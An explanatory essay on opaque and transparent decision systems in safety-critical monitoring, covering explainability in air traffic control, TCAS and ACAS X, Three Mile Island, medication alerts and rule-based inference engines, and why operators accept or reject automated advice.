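# Gray-box and black-box decision systems in safety-critical monitoring, and why operators ask for reasons

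## Monitoring systems, and what makes one a black box or a gray box

A monitoring system is software that tracks a process, detects or predicts trouble in it and often proposes an action. Air traffic control centres use such software to spot aircraft on converging paths, nuclear plants to detect drifting coolant pressure, and hospitals to flag patients whose vital signs are getting worse. A trained person, the operator, watches the same process and is responsible for what happens to it. A proposed action is called an advisory, and the operator may accept, change or reject it.

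Older monitoring systems follow rules written by engineers. Newer ones often contain a model fitted to a large body of data, usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units with numerical weights learned in training. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report to NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) argue that engineers turn to machine learning mostly where they cannot write the behaviour they want as explainable logic. If that is right, engineers cannot easily remove the opacity later, because they chose a learned model for lack of an explainable alternative.

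### From sensor to record

For example, an air traffic controller might be handling two airliners at the same altitude. The system predicts that they will pass 4 nautical miles apart in six minutes. The rules require them to be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the system proposes that one of them turn right by 10 degrees.

That one-line advisory comes near the end of a chain of steps. The first is sensing. Radar and the aircraft's own transponders report positions every few seconds, with some error. Software then estimates the state of the process, in this case by combining each aircraft's position reports into a track with a position, speed and direction. Estimation is harder in a hospital, where the clinician wants to know about an infection but the sensors measure pulse and temperature. Next, the system projects both tracks forward, finds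 a gap of 4 miles and compares it with the required 5. It then searches for a remedy among turns, climbs and speed changes, and displays one.

The controller now decides what to do. How much is left to the controller depends on how much authority the designers gave the software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet law. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the software may select and perform an action, while the person oversees it and can override it. The two-airliner case belongs to Level 1 because neither airliner turns until the controller speaks to the pilot.

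The last step is to keep a record, which EASA wants to be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the interactions between system and user. The airline or control centre uses this data to monitor daily safety, the manufacturer uses it to detect when live inputs drift from what the designers assumed, and accident investigators use it to work out what happened. The crash-proof flight recorder, which newspapers call a "black box", belongs to this step. It exists to make events traceable and is unrelated to the black boxes discussed below.

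The controller mentally goes through much of the same chain. EASA, following the engineer Mica Endsley, defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting where they will be shortly, which roughly correspond to sensing, estimating and predicting. A controller can therefore disagree with an advisory at any step in the chain. One controller might distrust the radar track. Another might accept the track but know that one of the aircraft is about to descend, so the projection is wrong. A third might agree that there is a conflict but think a right turn is a poor way to solve it. All three reject the same advisory, but different information would have helped each of them.

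### Black, white and gray

In a black-box system, the user can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system turns one into the other. In a white box, the user can inspect and follow every step. In a gray box, some steps are explicit and checkable, while others, usually learned from data, are not.

The word "gray" comes from system identification, the engineering practice of building mathematical models of changing systems from measurements. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) calls a problem black-box if the modeller has only measurements to work from, and gray-box if the modeller also has other information about the system. Some authors reserve "gray-box" for cases where the equations come from physics and only their constants are unknown.

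*Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) writes that narrower case as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ)

ŷ = h(x, u, θ)

Here x is the state of the system, u is the input that drives it, ŷ is the measurement that the model predicts, and θ stands for the unknown constants. The functions f and h come from physics, and only θ is fitted to data. The paper calls the model "snow-white" if every constant is known and "off-white" if some must be fitted, and it adds that there are several shades of gray beyond that. It also warns that faults in the physical part can corrupt the fitted constants. For example, if an engineer models a pump and leaves out friction, the fitting procedure will compensate by changing another constant, which will then look like a measured property of the pump but be wrong.

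*Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (2026) includes a model of an electrical circuit that is closer to a black box. The modellers know the equations for the capacitor and the inductor and need only their two values. A neural network learns the rest, including the effect of the resistance. The data now determine an entire function instead of a handful of numbers, and nobody can tell what that function means from the network's weights.

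The term changes meaning a little when applied to decision systems, which causes confusion. In modelling, the shade describes where a model came from, but in a control room it describes what a person can follow. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, connect the two: white-box models are transparent and explainable because they rest on detailed knowledge of the physical system. This is often true, but there are exceptions. A straight line fitted to data without any theory is a black-box model by origin, yet a nurse with a pocket calculator can follow it. A large airflow simulation may come entirely from physics and still be too complex for anyone to trace one of its results by hand.

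The most widely applicable definition of a gray box considers each component separately. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) describes a gray-box model as one in which some components come from first principles and others capture only a relation between cause and effect. The same definition applies to a gray-box monitoring system if "component" is replaced with "step". It fits EASA's description of an AI-based system well. The learned model sits inside a unit with conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, and that unit sits among traditional subsystems. A system that people call a black box may therefore contain a good deal of ordinary, readable code. Asking which step is opaque, and how much the advisory depends on it, is more useful than labeling the whole system.

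### Opaque to whom?

Whether a system is a black box or a gray box also depends on who is trying to understand it. A company could publish every weight of its conflict-detection network, and an air traffic controller (ATCO) would understand it no better. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example, a tool that reveals its algorithm to users who can't understand it because it is too complex.

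In 2018, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton split transparency into parts. The most demanding is simulatability, which *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) illustrates with a system that predicts whether a student will fail a physics exam from two scores, one for knowledge of physics and one for knowing how to go about solving problems. The system is simulatable if a user can trace by hand how much each score contributed to the prediction. A teacher can do this with two scores, but nobody can do it with the millions of weights in a big neural network, not even its developers, who have instruments and time that a controller lacks. Another part, algorithmic transparency, is how well people understand the behavior of the learning algorithm that trained the system. Understanding that behavior takes more than a published description of the algorithm's steps, and Lipton judged that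 modern deep learning lacks this kind of transparency.

Training also affects whether a system is a black box or a gray box to the person using it. EASA uses the term "latent" explainability for what users learned about a system beforehand, which lets them work out why it has just done something. An advisory that confuses a newcomer may be obvious to a colleague who has spent a week with the simulator.

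Whether a system is called a black box also depends on what its screen shows. ARTIMATION, a European research project that Fennedy and colleagues review, compared three displays for controllers and named the plainest one "Black Box". It showed only the algorithm's proposed solution, while a second display added coloured zones for good and bad solutions. Experiments with operators often use "black box" in this sense, to describe what the operator sees, so a result about a bare display is little evidence of whether the algorithm behind it was simple or deep.

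### Transparency, explainability and justification

Writers on AI use "transparency" and "explainability" almost interchangeably, and Fennedy and colleagues complain, with reason, that this muddles the research. EASA (2026) also blurs them, giving "transparency and explainability" a single table row in a summary of its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

Transparency is the extent to which a system's internal workings can be seen, whether or not the viewer understands them. Explainability concerns what a person can be helped to understand. EASA defines it as the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", in suitable detail and at a suitable time, "on how an AI/ML application produces its results". An explanation is one piece of such information. The definition includes timing because a controller cannot use even a correct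 explanation if it arrives after the aircraft have passed.

For Fennedy and colleagues, a system is transparent if users can see what it is doing and how it works, and explainable if they can learn why it did one thing and not another. Their table presents transparency as the foundation of explainability. But their text describes a tool that is explainable without being transparent. It reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes", while its maker keeps the internal logic secret. The table and the example cannot both be right in general, and the example is more convincing.

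It also brings out a third idea, justification, which means the grounds for acting on an advisory. These may differ from whatever produced the advisory. The line about converging paths gives the controller a reason to act that can be checked against the radar picture, but it does not describe a computation. A network might learn to imitate thousands of past instructions by controllers without ever calculating a distance. A separate routine could still truthfully attach the message "predicted gap 4 miles, minimum 5" to the network's proposal. The message would give sound grounds for acting, but it would be false as an account of how the network reached its output. A complete printout of the network's internal activity would be accurate but would give the controller no reason to turn an aircraft.

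EASA has no separate term for justification, but one of its objectives comes close. Under that objective, an explanation is relevant only if the receiver can use it "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action", which means judging whether the action is a good one. The agency's definition of explainability concerns how the result came about. The same information will often serve both purposes, but the imitating network shows how it can serve one and not the other.

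EASA divides explainability by audience because different people need different answers. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, who want to anticipate what the system will do, understand what it has just done and judge how far to trust it. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. They want to relate inputs to outputs, find bias in the data and identify the conditions under which the model performs badly. They can use detail that would overwhelm a controller, and they have more time to read it.

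*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) counts three types in the scheme because it separates developers from those who deal with governance and maintenance, whereas EASA's 2024 text groups them together. In June 2026 the agency opened a draft of the next issue for comment. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and to systems that learn by trial and error. It keeps the division between operational and development explainability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's walkthrough of the draft.

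### One advisory from three boxes

In the example of the two airliners, a black box gives the controller the advisory "turn right 10 degrees". It may also give a confidence figure, and the control centre may know how often earlier advisories of this kind turned out well. This information is useful, but it describes the system in general. To check the advisory for this pair of aircraft, the controller can only work out an answer alone and compare it with the system's.

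A white box can show the whole calculation. Suppose both aircraft fly at 450 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. The software takes the position of one relative to the other, r, and their relative velocity, v. If neither changes course, they are closest at time t = −(r · v) / |v|², and the distance between them is then the length of r + vt. Here, the time is six minutes and the distance is 4 miles. The software then repeats the calculation for a turn by the aircraft that would pass behind. Turning 10 degrees right takes it further behind the other and increases the distance to about 9.5 miles, while turning 10 degrees left reduces it to about 1.6 miles. No controller will do this arithmetic at the desk, but the controller can see on the screen that a right turn takes one aircraft behind the other, and an investigator can check the calculation later with a calculator.

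The white box can still be wrong. Its calculation assumes straight lines, steady speeds and a pilot who turns at once, but real aircraft meet changing winds and crews take time to respond. A model trained on many past flights might well predict the paths better, which is the reason to use one. EASA's worked examples include a learned model that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend.

With such a model in the prediction step, the system becomes a gray box. A network forecasts where each aircraft will be, and the remaining steps use explicit geometry and the 5-mile rule. The controller can see both forecast positions, the 4-mile gap, the rule it breaks, and the result of each turn the software tried. But the controller cannot get a followable reason why the network put an aircraft at that spot and not two miles further on. EASA's objectives partly address this limitation by calling for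 the system to be able to indicate the learned part's confidence level and monitor whether its inputs lie within the range the developers designed it for.

The system would also be a gray box if the designers had instead used geometry to find the conflict and a learned model to choose the remedy. The controller could then confirm that the two aircraft will pass too close, but would have to trust that a right turn is better than a climb.

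## Why operators refuse advice they cannot check, and when they accept it

Pilots' and controllers' associations have published what they want from systems that their members cannot fully follow. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 joint position by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), states that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, and should be free to reject them all and to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The two associations consider black boxes "unsuitable" for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance.

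They are also suspicious of official efforts to build trust in AI. They think trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of what a system can and cannot do. By their standard, an advisory like "turn right 10 degrees" would fail even if it came from a white box, because it offers only one option. A list with a turn, a climb and a speed change, each with a confidence figure, would come closer to passing.

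The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) warns in its guidance document *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) that people gradually and irretrievably lose control when technology they do not fully understand replaces human functions. A one-page statement in IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) adds that everyone involved in a design should discuss whether the AI or the controller is in control. By April 2026, IFATCA's working group wanted automation that provides recommendations and explanations instead of opaque decisions. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) also argues that nobody can reasonably hold controllers fully accountable for the errors of opaque automation they had no power to influence.

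In *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), the controllers' federation IFATCA asks for recommendations that controllers can understand, but adds that controllers do not want to learn how to program the machine.

All these bodies also defend their members' jobs, pay and legal position. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to give collective consent before anyone trains an AI system on their flight data, and they want a legal agreement that pays pilots for it. IFATCA's 2024 guidance lists resistance from operators who "could legitimately fear for their jobs" among the challenges of introducing AI. A rule that a human must always decide also protects jobs. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but the papers are better evidence of what the professions want than of why a particular controller rejects a particular advisory.

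Operators may refuse advice for four reasons, which the position papers tend not to distinguish: they will have to answer for the result, they need to catch the system's errors, they cannot tell what it will do next, or it has raised too many false alarms. Explaining the advice is not always the best way to address these concerns.

### Responsibility without the means to check

A controller who tells a pilot to turn is responsible for that turn, whoever or whatever suggested it. Facility managers are in a similar position, though an overheated office is rarely dangerous. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that use AI to run heating and lighting. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants and regulators, so they need to understand why the AI made a decision.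 If they don't trust the system, they disable it. The paper calls explainability a prerequisite for adoption, based on project experience rather than a formal study.

In air traffic control, the effect of responsibility is less obvious. IFATCA's 2025 paper on liability quotes the federation's existing policy that a controller is not responsible if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer than the required minimum). But the federation expects that a controller who ignored the advice, convinced it was wrong, would in practice take the blame if the aircraft then came too close. It also concedes that national courts decide such matters, regardless of its policy.

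If the federation is right about this, fear of blame pushes controllers towards obeying the machine. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the chance that an advisory is right, F the penalty for following a wrong one, and R the penalty for rejecting a right one. A controller who cannot check the advisory, and who cares only about avoiding penalties, will follow it if

(1 − p)F < pR, which is the same as p > F / (F + R).

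If the penalties for following wrong advice and refusing right advice are equal, the advice needs to be right more than half the time. If the penalty for following wrong advice is nine times larger, the advice needs to be right more than 90% of the time, so it makes sense to refuse a system that is right 85% of the time. If the law excuses anyone who did what the system proposed, F is zero and the controller should follow almost anything. Real controllers also care about the aircraft, but ECA and IFALPA raise the same worry when they write that unclear liability may lead to behaviour that is meant to offload blame and conflicts with the best decision.

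Responsibility is therefore a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations are necessary. A legislature could change F and R without making any advisory clearer. IFATCA's policy goes some way in this direction by calling for a controller's responsibility to shrink as automation grows and as the controller's ability to intervene falls. In its 2025 paper, IFATCA also argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. The law cannot, however, give controllers a chance to discover that advice is bad before the aircraft turns.

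### Catching the machine's mistakes

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied operators in process plants, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, human judgement is a doubtful standard for what is acceptable.

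Bainbridge concluded that when a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a pace they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps to see where the disagreement begins. This is an early argument for the white box, and Bainbridge made it while accepting that a white box may perform worse.

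The argument assumes that the operator is often right when the operator and the automatic system disagree, but the operators were wrong at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in a tank called the pressurizer and concluded that the cooling system had too much water. Within minutes they shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other. But the reactor was losing water, and steam bubbles forming in the cooling system soon pushed the level in the tank even higher.

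The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They would have done better to obey the automatic system blindly than to follow their own reasoning. Besides operator error, the Commission criticised the operators' training, confusing procedures and the control room. The instruments showed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was turning into steam, so they overrode the automatic system without knowing why its action was correct.

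Whether a human check helps therefore depends on how well the operator can tell good advice from bad. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 advisories are wrong, and an operator rejects 15 of those but also 5% of the good ones. The operator then rejects 49 good advisories to stop 15 bad ones. This works well if the operator's own solution is nearly as good as the rejected one, as when a controller prefers a climb to a turn, but it is very dangerous if the rejected advice was to keep cooling a reactor.

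Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. An explanation that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve would have the same drawback.

### Knowing what the system will do next

Pilots have worked with complicated automation for decades, and much of what they complain about is being surprised by it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can steer the aircraft along a planned route and manage its climbs and descents. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not see how the system calculated a descent. They could not picture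 the path it had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Pilots with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers are better evidence of the kinds of trouble than of how common they are.

In one incident, a crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 and they never changed the entry. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the crew tried to work out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

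Sarter and Woods also took 20 pilots through a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting it, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary. The pilots had little trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, so an ordinary flight would not have revealed these gaps in their understanding.

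None of this confusion came from a neural network. Engineers had written the system's rules, and it still baffled the people who flew it.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions pilots ask when automation surprises them, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" An automation surprise, as the paper uses the term, occurs when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off, and by then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in understanding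 how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and about to do.

Only one of those conditions concerns how well people understand the system's workings. A display of the current mode, the target altitude and the next planned change would have helped the crew that missed its descent more than a full account of the descent calculation. Operators therefore have a strong reason to want information that helps them anticipate the system's behavior, but much of that information concerns what the system is set to do rather than how it calculates this.

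Surprised pilots seldom stopped using the automation entirely. Woods and Sarter heard about features that crews did not use, and training managers told them that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Some refusals have little to do with predictability. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with the value of skill. Operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they have to, and skill also gives them much of their status, so a better explanation on the screen would not meet either need.

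### A history of false alarms

Hospitals have the best counts of how often professionals dismiss a computer's advice. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

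Doctors can have good reasons for overriding alerts, even when they do it often. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode about 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The share varied widely by type of alert, with 92% of allergy overrides judged appropriate but only 12% of those for kidney function. A doctor who dismisses an allergy warning often knows that the patient has taken the drug before without harm.

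Doctors dismissed these alerts even though the alerts usually give a reason, such as the name of the other drug or the recorded allergy, so a lack of explanation was usually not the problem. Often the reason was true but irrelevant to the patient. In the kidney cases it was usually relevant, and doctors ignored it anyway.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. If an emergency is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and a system detects 99% of emergencies but also goes off in 1% of the other checks, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, most participants roughly matched their response rate to the proportion of alarms that were true. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms because a quarter are genuine will miss most of the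 genuine ones, unless they can tell which ones are genuine.

True alarms can be useless too. More than 100 alarms went off during the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. One operator told the Commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

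Evidence from air traffic control suggests that operators can keep responding to real alarms even when many alarms are false. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at five American control centres and classed 45% of them as false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, but the study found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. This is probably because they can tell from the radar picture within a second or two whether an alert is real. If so, false alarms do the most damage where operators cannot check them quickly, which is another reason to give operators advice they can check.

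### A command that pilots obey without a reason

For more than thirty years, airliners have carried a system that gives pilots a single order, without reasons, seconds before a possible collision. Airlines train their pilots to obey it at once, although the cases described so far would suggest that pilots would reject it.

The machine is TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of controllers on the ground by sending radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, roughly once a second. From the replies it works out the distance to each aircraft, how fast that distance is shrinking, and the other aircraft's altitude. Its main measure of danger is a time, called tau:

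τ = distance / closing speed

Two airliners that are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau of 35 seconds. TCAS II first warns the crew about the traffic so that they can look for it. If tau then falls below a second threshold, which lies between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also too close vertically, the system issues a command called a "resolution advisory", which pilots are supposed to follow.

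The software first chooses whether the aircraft should climb or descend. Suppose that both aircraft are flying level at about 35,000 feet and that the other one is 200 feet higher. The software assumes that the pilot will take five seconds to react and will then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. With 35 seconds left, the aircraft can move about 700 feet. A climb would put it about 500 feet above the other aircraft, while a descent would put it about 900 feet below, so the software chooses the descent. It then picks the mildest manoeuvre that still gives enough vertical distance, which is 600 feet at this altitude. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew goes up and the other down. The pilot hears "Descend, descend" and sees the required rate of descent on an instrument.

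Engineers wrote those rules by hand, and they can follow them with a pencil. The rules of the successor, ACAS X, come from a different process, which Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The designers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, wrote down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, together with a list of costs. A near collision has a very high cost. Disturbing the crew with an unnecessary command has a small one, and so does reversing a command that the crew is already following. A computer then works out, before any aircraft takes off, the expected total cost Q of every possible command a in every situation s:

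Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the situation s will turn into s′ one second later. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the minimum means that the system will choose the lowest-cost command a′ then too. A situation consists of a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are dangerously close horizontally, and the command already on display. The results are stored in a large table. In flight, ACAS X uses its imperfect measurements to estimate how likely each situation is, weights the table's costs by those probabilities, and issues the command with the lowest average cost.

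An engineer can inspect the costs and the model, and can recalculate any number in the table. But each number is an average over a huge number of possible futures, so nobody can explain in a sentence short enough for a cockpit why "climb" had a slightly lower cost than "descend". Pilots lose nothing by this, because they got no reasons from TCAS II either.

The rule that pilots must obey these commands was not always so clear. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS II and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.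 They collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev's crew seemed to have a good reason to ignore TCAS II, because a controller watching the radar had told them to do something else. But the controller did not know what TCAS II had commanded, and the Boeing's crew was flying a manoeuvre that was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS II were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction should take priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS II command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports that it is responding to a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.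 A later version of the software, 7.1, is better at reversing a command when one of the crews moves the wrong way.

The four reasons don't cover one consideration raised by the Überlingen collision. When two crews have to do opposite things within seconds, each is safe only if the other is predictable. A pilot who stops to weigh the reasons endangers the other crew, even if the reasoning is good.

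Pilots obey less reliably than their training suggests. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, used radar data to report how crews near Boston responded to commands to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and as strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that a climb was unnecessary. The figures are old and cover one kind of command in one busy area, so they are a poor guide to compliance today. But they show that some pilots who have information of their own will use it despite their training. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre.

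Pilots have some understanding of the TCAS II commands they follow. They learn in training what triggers a command, they usually get a warning about the traffic beforehand, and they can see the other aircraft as a symbol on a display. They also know the basic reason for every command, that an aircraft may hit them in less than a minute, but they don't get a reason for going down rather than up.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

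Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London uses that history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against a general demand for explainable AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think doctors should have withheld these drugs until their mechanisms were known.

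London also argues that medical theories about mechanisms are often wrong, so a plausible explanation can be worse than none. In cardiology, for example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors reasoned that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised trial, tested this around 1990. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on two of them as on a placebo. The explanation was clear, checkable and accepted by experts, and only a count of deaths showed that it was wrong. London concludes that if careful testing shows a system to be accurate and reliable at a specific task, doctors may be right to prefer it to a less accurate system that they can interpret.

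London's argument is a serious challenge to the position papers because, if it is right, understanding is not what makes advice safe. One reply is that operators may not have to choose between understanding and accuracy, since the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones. London's argument also depends on a comparison with drugs, which has some weak points.

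A lithium tablet contains the same substance this year as last year, but a company can update a model every month, and a hospital can change the equipment that supplies the model's data. A doctor who prescribes a drug can usually watch the patient for days and stop if something goes wrong, while a controller who turns an airliner has only minutes. The largest difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. In a well-known case that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals had given them more intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in danger. Doctors could spot the problem before anyone used the model on patients because a readable model of the same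 data showed the asthma rule, whereas a test of accuracy on past records would have made the model look excellent.

London can answer this, because he insists on testing a system for the exact purpose it will serve, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. He is right, but his answer makes it harder to do without explanations. Somebody has to run a trial of the system's decisions, because accuracy on old data is not enough.

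### When proof of performance is enough

TCAS II meets conditions that few other systems meet. It deals with one danger and can only command the pilot to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending, so engineers can simulate millions of encounters like the ones it will face. They could not do the same for a general control-room assistant, because nobody could list in advance the situations it would face.

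Long testing is needed to show that a system rarely fails. If a system has handled n independent cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one advisory in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, a control centre would need 300,000 advisories without a dangerous error. At 100 a day, that would take more than eight years, and a major change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the count. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only to the extent that simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

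Operators who have no time to deliberate can't use an explanation, but that doesn't show that the system deserves trust. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that where a failure develops within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever the investment, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted quickly, but it had not been proven reliable. It had a narrow task, pushing the nose down in certain conditions, and it acted without asking the crew. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and after false readings from that sensor, two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

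Clear liability perhaps does the most to make people follow advice, though it does the least to make the advice correct. Since the 2003 rule change, a pilot must follow TCAS II even against a controller's instruction, and the controller is then no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from the traffic involved. By contrast, IFATCA could not say in 2025 whether a controller who rejects an optional advisory and then loses separation would be liable. Even an excellent performance record for the advisory system would not settle that question.

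Acceptance also depends on whether the operator is likely to have important information that the system lacks, and this condition may matter more than the others. In the last half-minute before a possible collision, the pilot usually has less information than the system, which has measured the closing speed and coordinated with the other aircraft. In the example of the two airliners six minutes apart, the controller may well know of a planned descent that is missing from the software's data. The controller could tell whether the software is wrong in this case from a line on the screen that reads "assumes both aircraft stay level", but not from proof that the software is right 99.9% of the time.

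## Logical reasoning: conclusions that can be traced to rules

A logical reasoning system works from facts and rules. A fact is a statement about the current case, such as "aircraft A is at 35,000 feet". A rule is a general statement of the form "if these conditions hold, this conclusion follows". A program called an inference engine applies the rules to the facts. Each conclusion comes from a particular rule and particular facts, so the program can store every step and show it to the operator.

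### A conflict and its proof

In the example of the two airliners, call the aircraft A and B and put both at 35,000 feet. The system's forecast has them 4 nautical miles apart in six minutes, and its flight data contain no instruction for either to climb or descend. Four rules are enough to detect the conflict:

1. If the system has no record of a level change for an aircraft, the aircraft will stay at its present altitude.
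2. If two aircraft will be less than 1,000 feet apart in altitude when they pass, they lack vertical separation.
3. If two aircraft will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally when they pass, they lack horizontal separation.
4. If two aircraft will lack both kinds of separation within the next eight minutes, they are in conflict.

A forward-chaining engine starts from the facts. Rule 1 gives the future altitude of each aircraft, rules 2 and 3 then apply, and their conclusions allow rule 4 to produce "conflict". The engine stops when no rule adds anything new. Forward chaining suits a control room because new radar data keep arriving.

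Backward chaining starts from the question "are A and B in conflict?" The engine looks for a rule with that conclusion, finds rule 4, and turns its conditions into new questions until it reaches facts. This suits consultations where someone has to supply each fact, because the engine requests only facts relevant to the question.

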